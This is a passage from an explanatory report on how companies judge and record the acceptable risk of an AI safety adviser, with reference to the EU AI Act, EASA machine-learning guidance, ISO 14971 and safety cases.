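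The definition gives no threshold, so two competent inspectors could disagree about how much caution a gap in knowledge requires. The regulations' rules on qualifying new technology help somewhat, since they refer to a DNV recommended practice that sorts technology by its level of uncertainty. A cautious company could still use the adviser, for example by limiting it to upsets, replacing a manual shutdown with an automatic one, or trying the adviser at a few sites first.

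Refusing the adviser is also risky, because it leaves the baseline risk in place. If the adviser works as hoped, each year of delay across 1,000 vessels like this one allows 0.3 overfills that it would have prevented, or about one every three years. If it has the hidden flaw, introducing it on all of them would add 4.5 overfills a year. A trial on 50 vessels would limit the increase to about 0.2 overfills a year while the company looks for the flaw, but it would also give up most of the benefit for as long as it lasts. A trial that continues with no date for a decision therefore has much the same effect as refusal.

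The oil executive who called not using AI the biggest risk was thinking partly of business. He expected deployment to determine which companies in the industry succeeded, though he also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers. Making the same argument on safety grounds requires evidence that a particular adviser performs better than the baseline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, including in ways that conventional methods could not. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, developers of an AI system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall could build it to an assurance level one step lower than its potential failures would otherwise require. This credit would not be available where a failure could be catastrophic.

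### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible and judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article doesn't specify a numerical limit, a baseline or a ratio of cost to benefit, so providers have to choose a test of acceptability and justify it.

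These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them from August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

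The final text of the regulation rewrites the definition of a safety component, although the political agreement behind it had seemed to leave the classification of systems alone. A component now has a safety function if the provider's intended purpose for it is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. A supplier could therefore try to keep an alarm-flood adviser out of the high-risk class by describing it as user assistance. This may not work, because the definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. Lootz and colleagues, writing before this change, expected the Act to treat AI in the offshore industry as high-risk.

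The AI Act applies to aviation through EASA's own rules. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, from 2021, covers AI that assists people, including advisory systems. Under this guidance, developers who cannot fully explain or verify a model should add a dedicated layer of protection if the resulting residual risk is too high. This could be a monitor that disables the AI and switches to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the user turn off a distracting function. The layer may have to be independent of the AI, and it cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment. "Residual risk" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, referring to the risk left by incomplete assurance of the model.

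Issue 02 of the EASA guidance (2024) kept a section on this kind of mitigation. EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to the essay on the draft, Issue 03 applies the extra mitigation to advanced automation with little or no human oversight. If the final version does the same, advisers would depend more on the other parts of the framework. These concept papers are not binding, and the binding rules are to come from a separate proposal of November 2025, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

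In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA also set out when an organisation's AI tools need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the qualification should match the risk. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A check by an operator who relies on the same sensors as the adviser would hardly be independent.

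**Medical devices.** The current edition of ISO 14971, from 2019, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Manufacturers must show that a device poses no unacceptable risk and that the benefits of its intended use outweigh the overall residual risk. This differs from the baseline test, because a device's benefits could outweigh its risks even if it is worse than the method it replaces.

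A companion document on machine learning went to a final vote that closed on 21 May 2026. ISO (2026) presents it as guidance that leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged. The document advises manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results do not influence them. It excludes large language models and other generative AI, so it would not cover an assistant like the one in the dermatology experiment.

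### Recording the decision in a safety case

Whichever test a company uses, it needs to record why it considered the risk acceptable. It can do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe its three elements. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* consists of facts such as test results, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

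For the vessel, the main claim might be that overfills with the adviser are no more frequent than in the baseline and as rare as reasonably practicable. That claim depends on several smaller ones, any of which can stop being true. The next table shows how a company could record them, with illustrative values.

| Claim | Evidence | Events that reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is wrong in at most 5% of upsets | Tests on new cases in the proportions of real use | New model version, new sensor, different mix of upsets |
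| Operators decide wrongly after at most 40% of wrong suggestions | Simulator sessions with wrong advice | New screen or style of explanation, new crew, long experience with the adviser |
| At most one routine suggestion in 10,000 is hazardous | Reviews of accepted and rejected suggestions | More demands on the shutdown than predicted |
| The shutdown fails on at most 1 demand in 100, independently of the adviser | Regular tests, check for shared sensors | Longer test interval, repeated overrides, discovery of a shared fault |
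| Further risk reduction would cost grossly more than it gains | List of rejected measures with costs and benefits | A measure becomes cheaper, or the estimated risk rises |

Engineers easily forget the last row because it can fail without any change at the plant. If a second trip cost 30 times its benefit when the company rejected it and now costs twice its benefit, the old decision no longer justifies doing without the trip.

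The safety case also needs the range around each number and the reasons for it. "At most 40%" means something different when it comes from 400 simulator responses than when it comes from the opinion of two engineers, even though the calculation uses the same figure. For this reason, Di Francesco and colleagues want auditors to reject single estimates and hand-picked examples. They also want companies to document which decisions depend on the model and to have people outside the development team validate it. An outside check matters because the company that writes the safety case usually also wants permission to use the system.

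Somebody has to monitor for the events that would reopen a case. In its 2021 guidance, EASA asks organisations to monitor AI in service against target values and thresholds over defined periods, and to retain the data for at least 30 days. Operators of a plant with one serious upset every two years would have to keep records much longer to see any trend.

In conventional engineering, a safety case mostly stays valid until the next design change or certification cycle. Lee and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when an application depends on a model that another company maintains. The supplier can update the model without notice, and the safety case then describes a system that is no longer running. In a related rule, the AI Act lets high-risk systems already on the market before its new deadlines stay there without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly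 changes their design. A plant that wants to know when its safety case has expired needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce every change. It also needs a way to keep the old version running until the new one has passed its tests.
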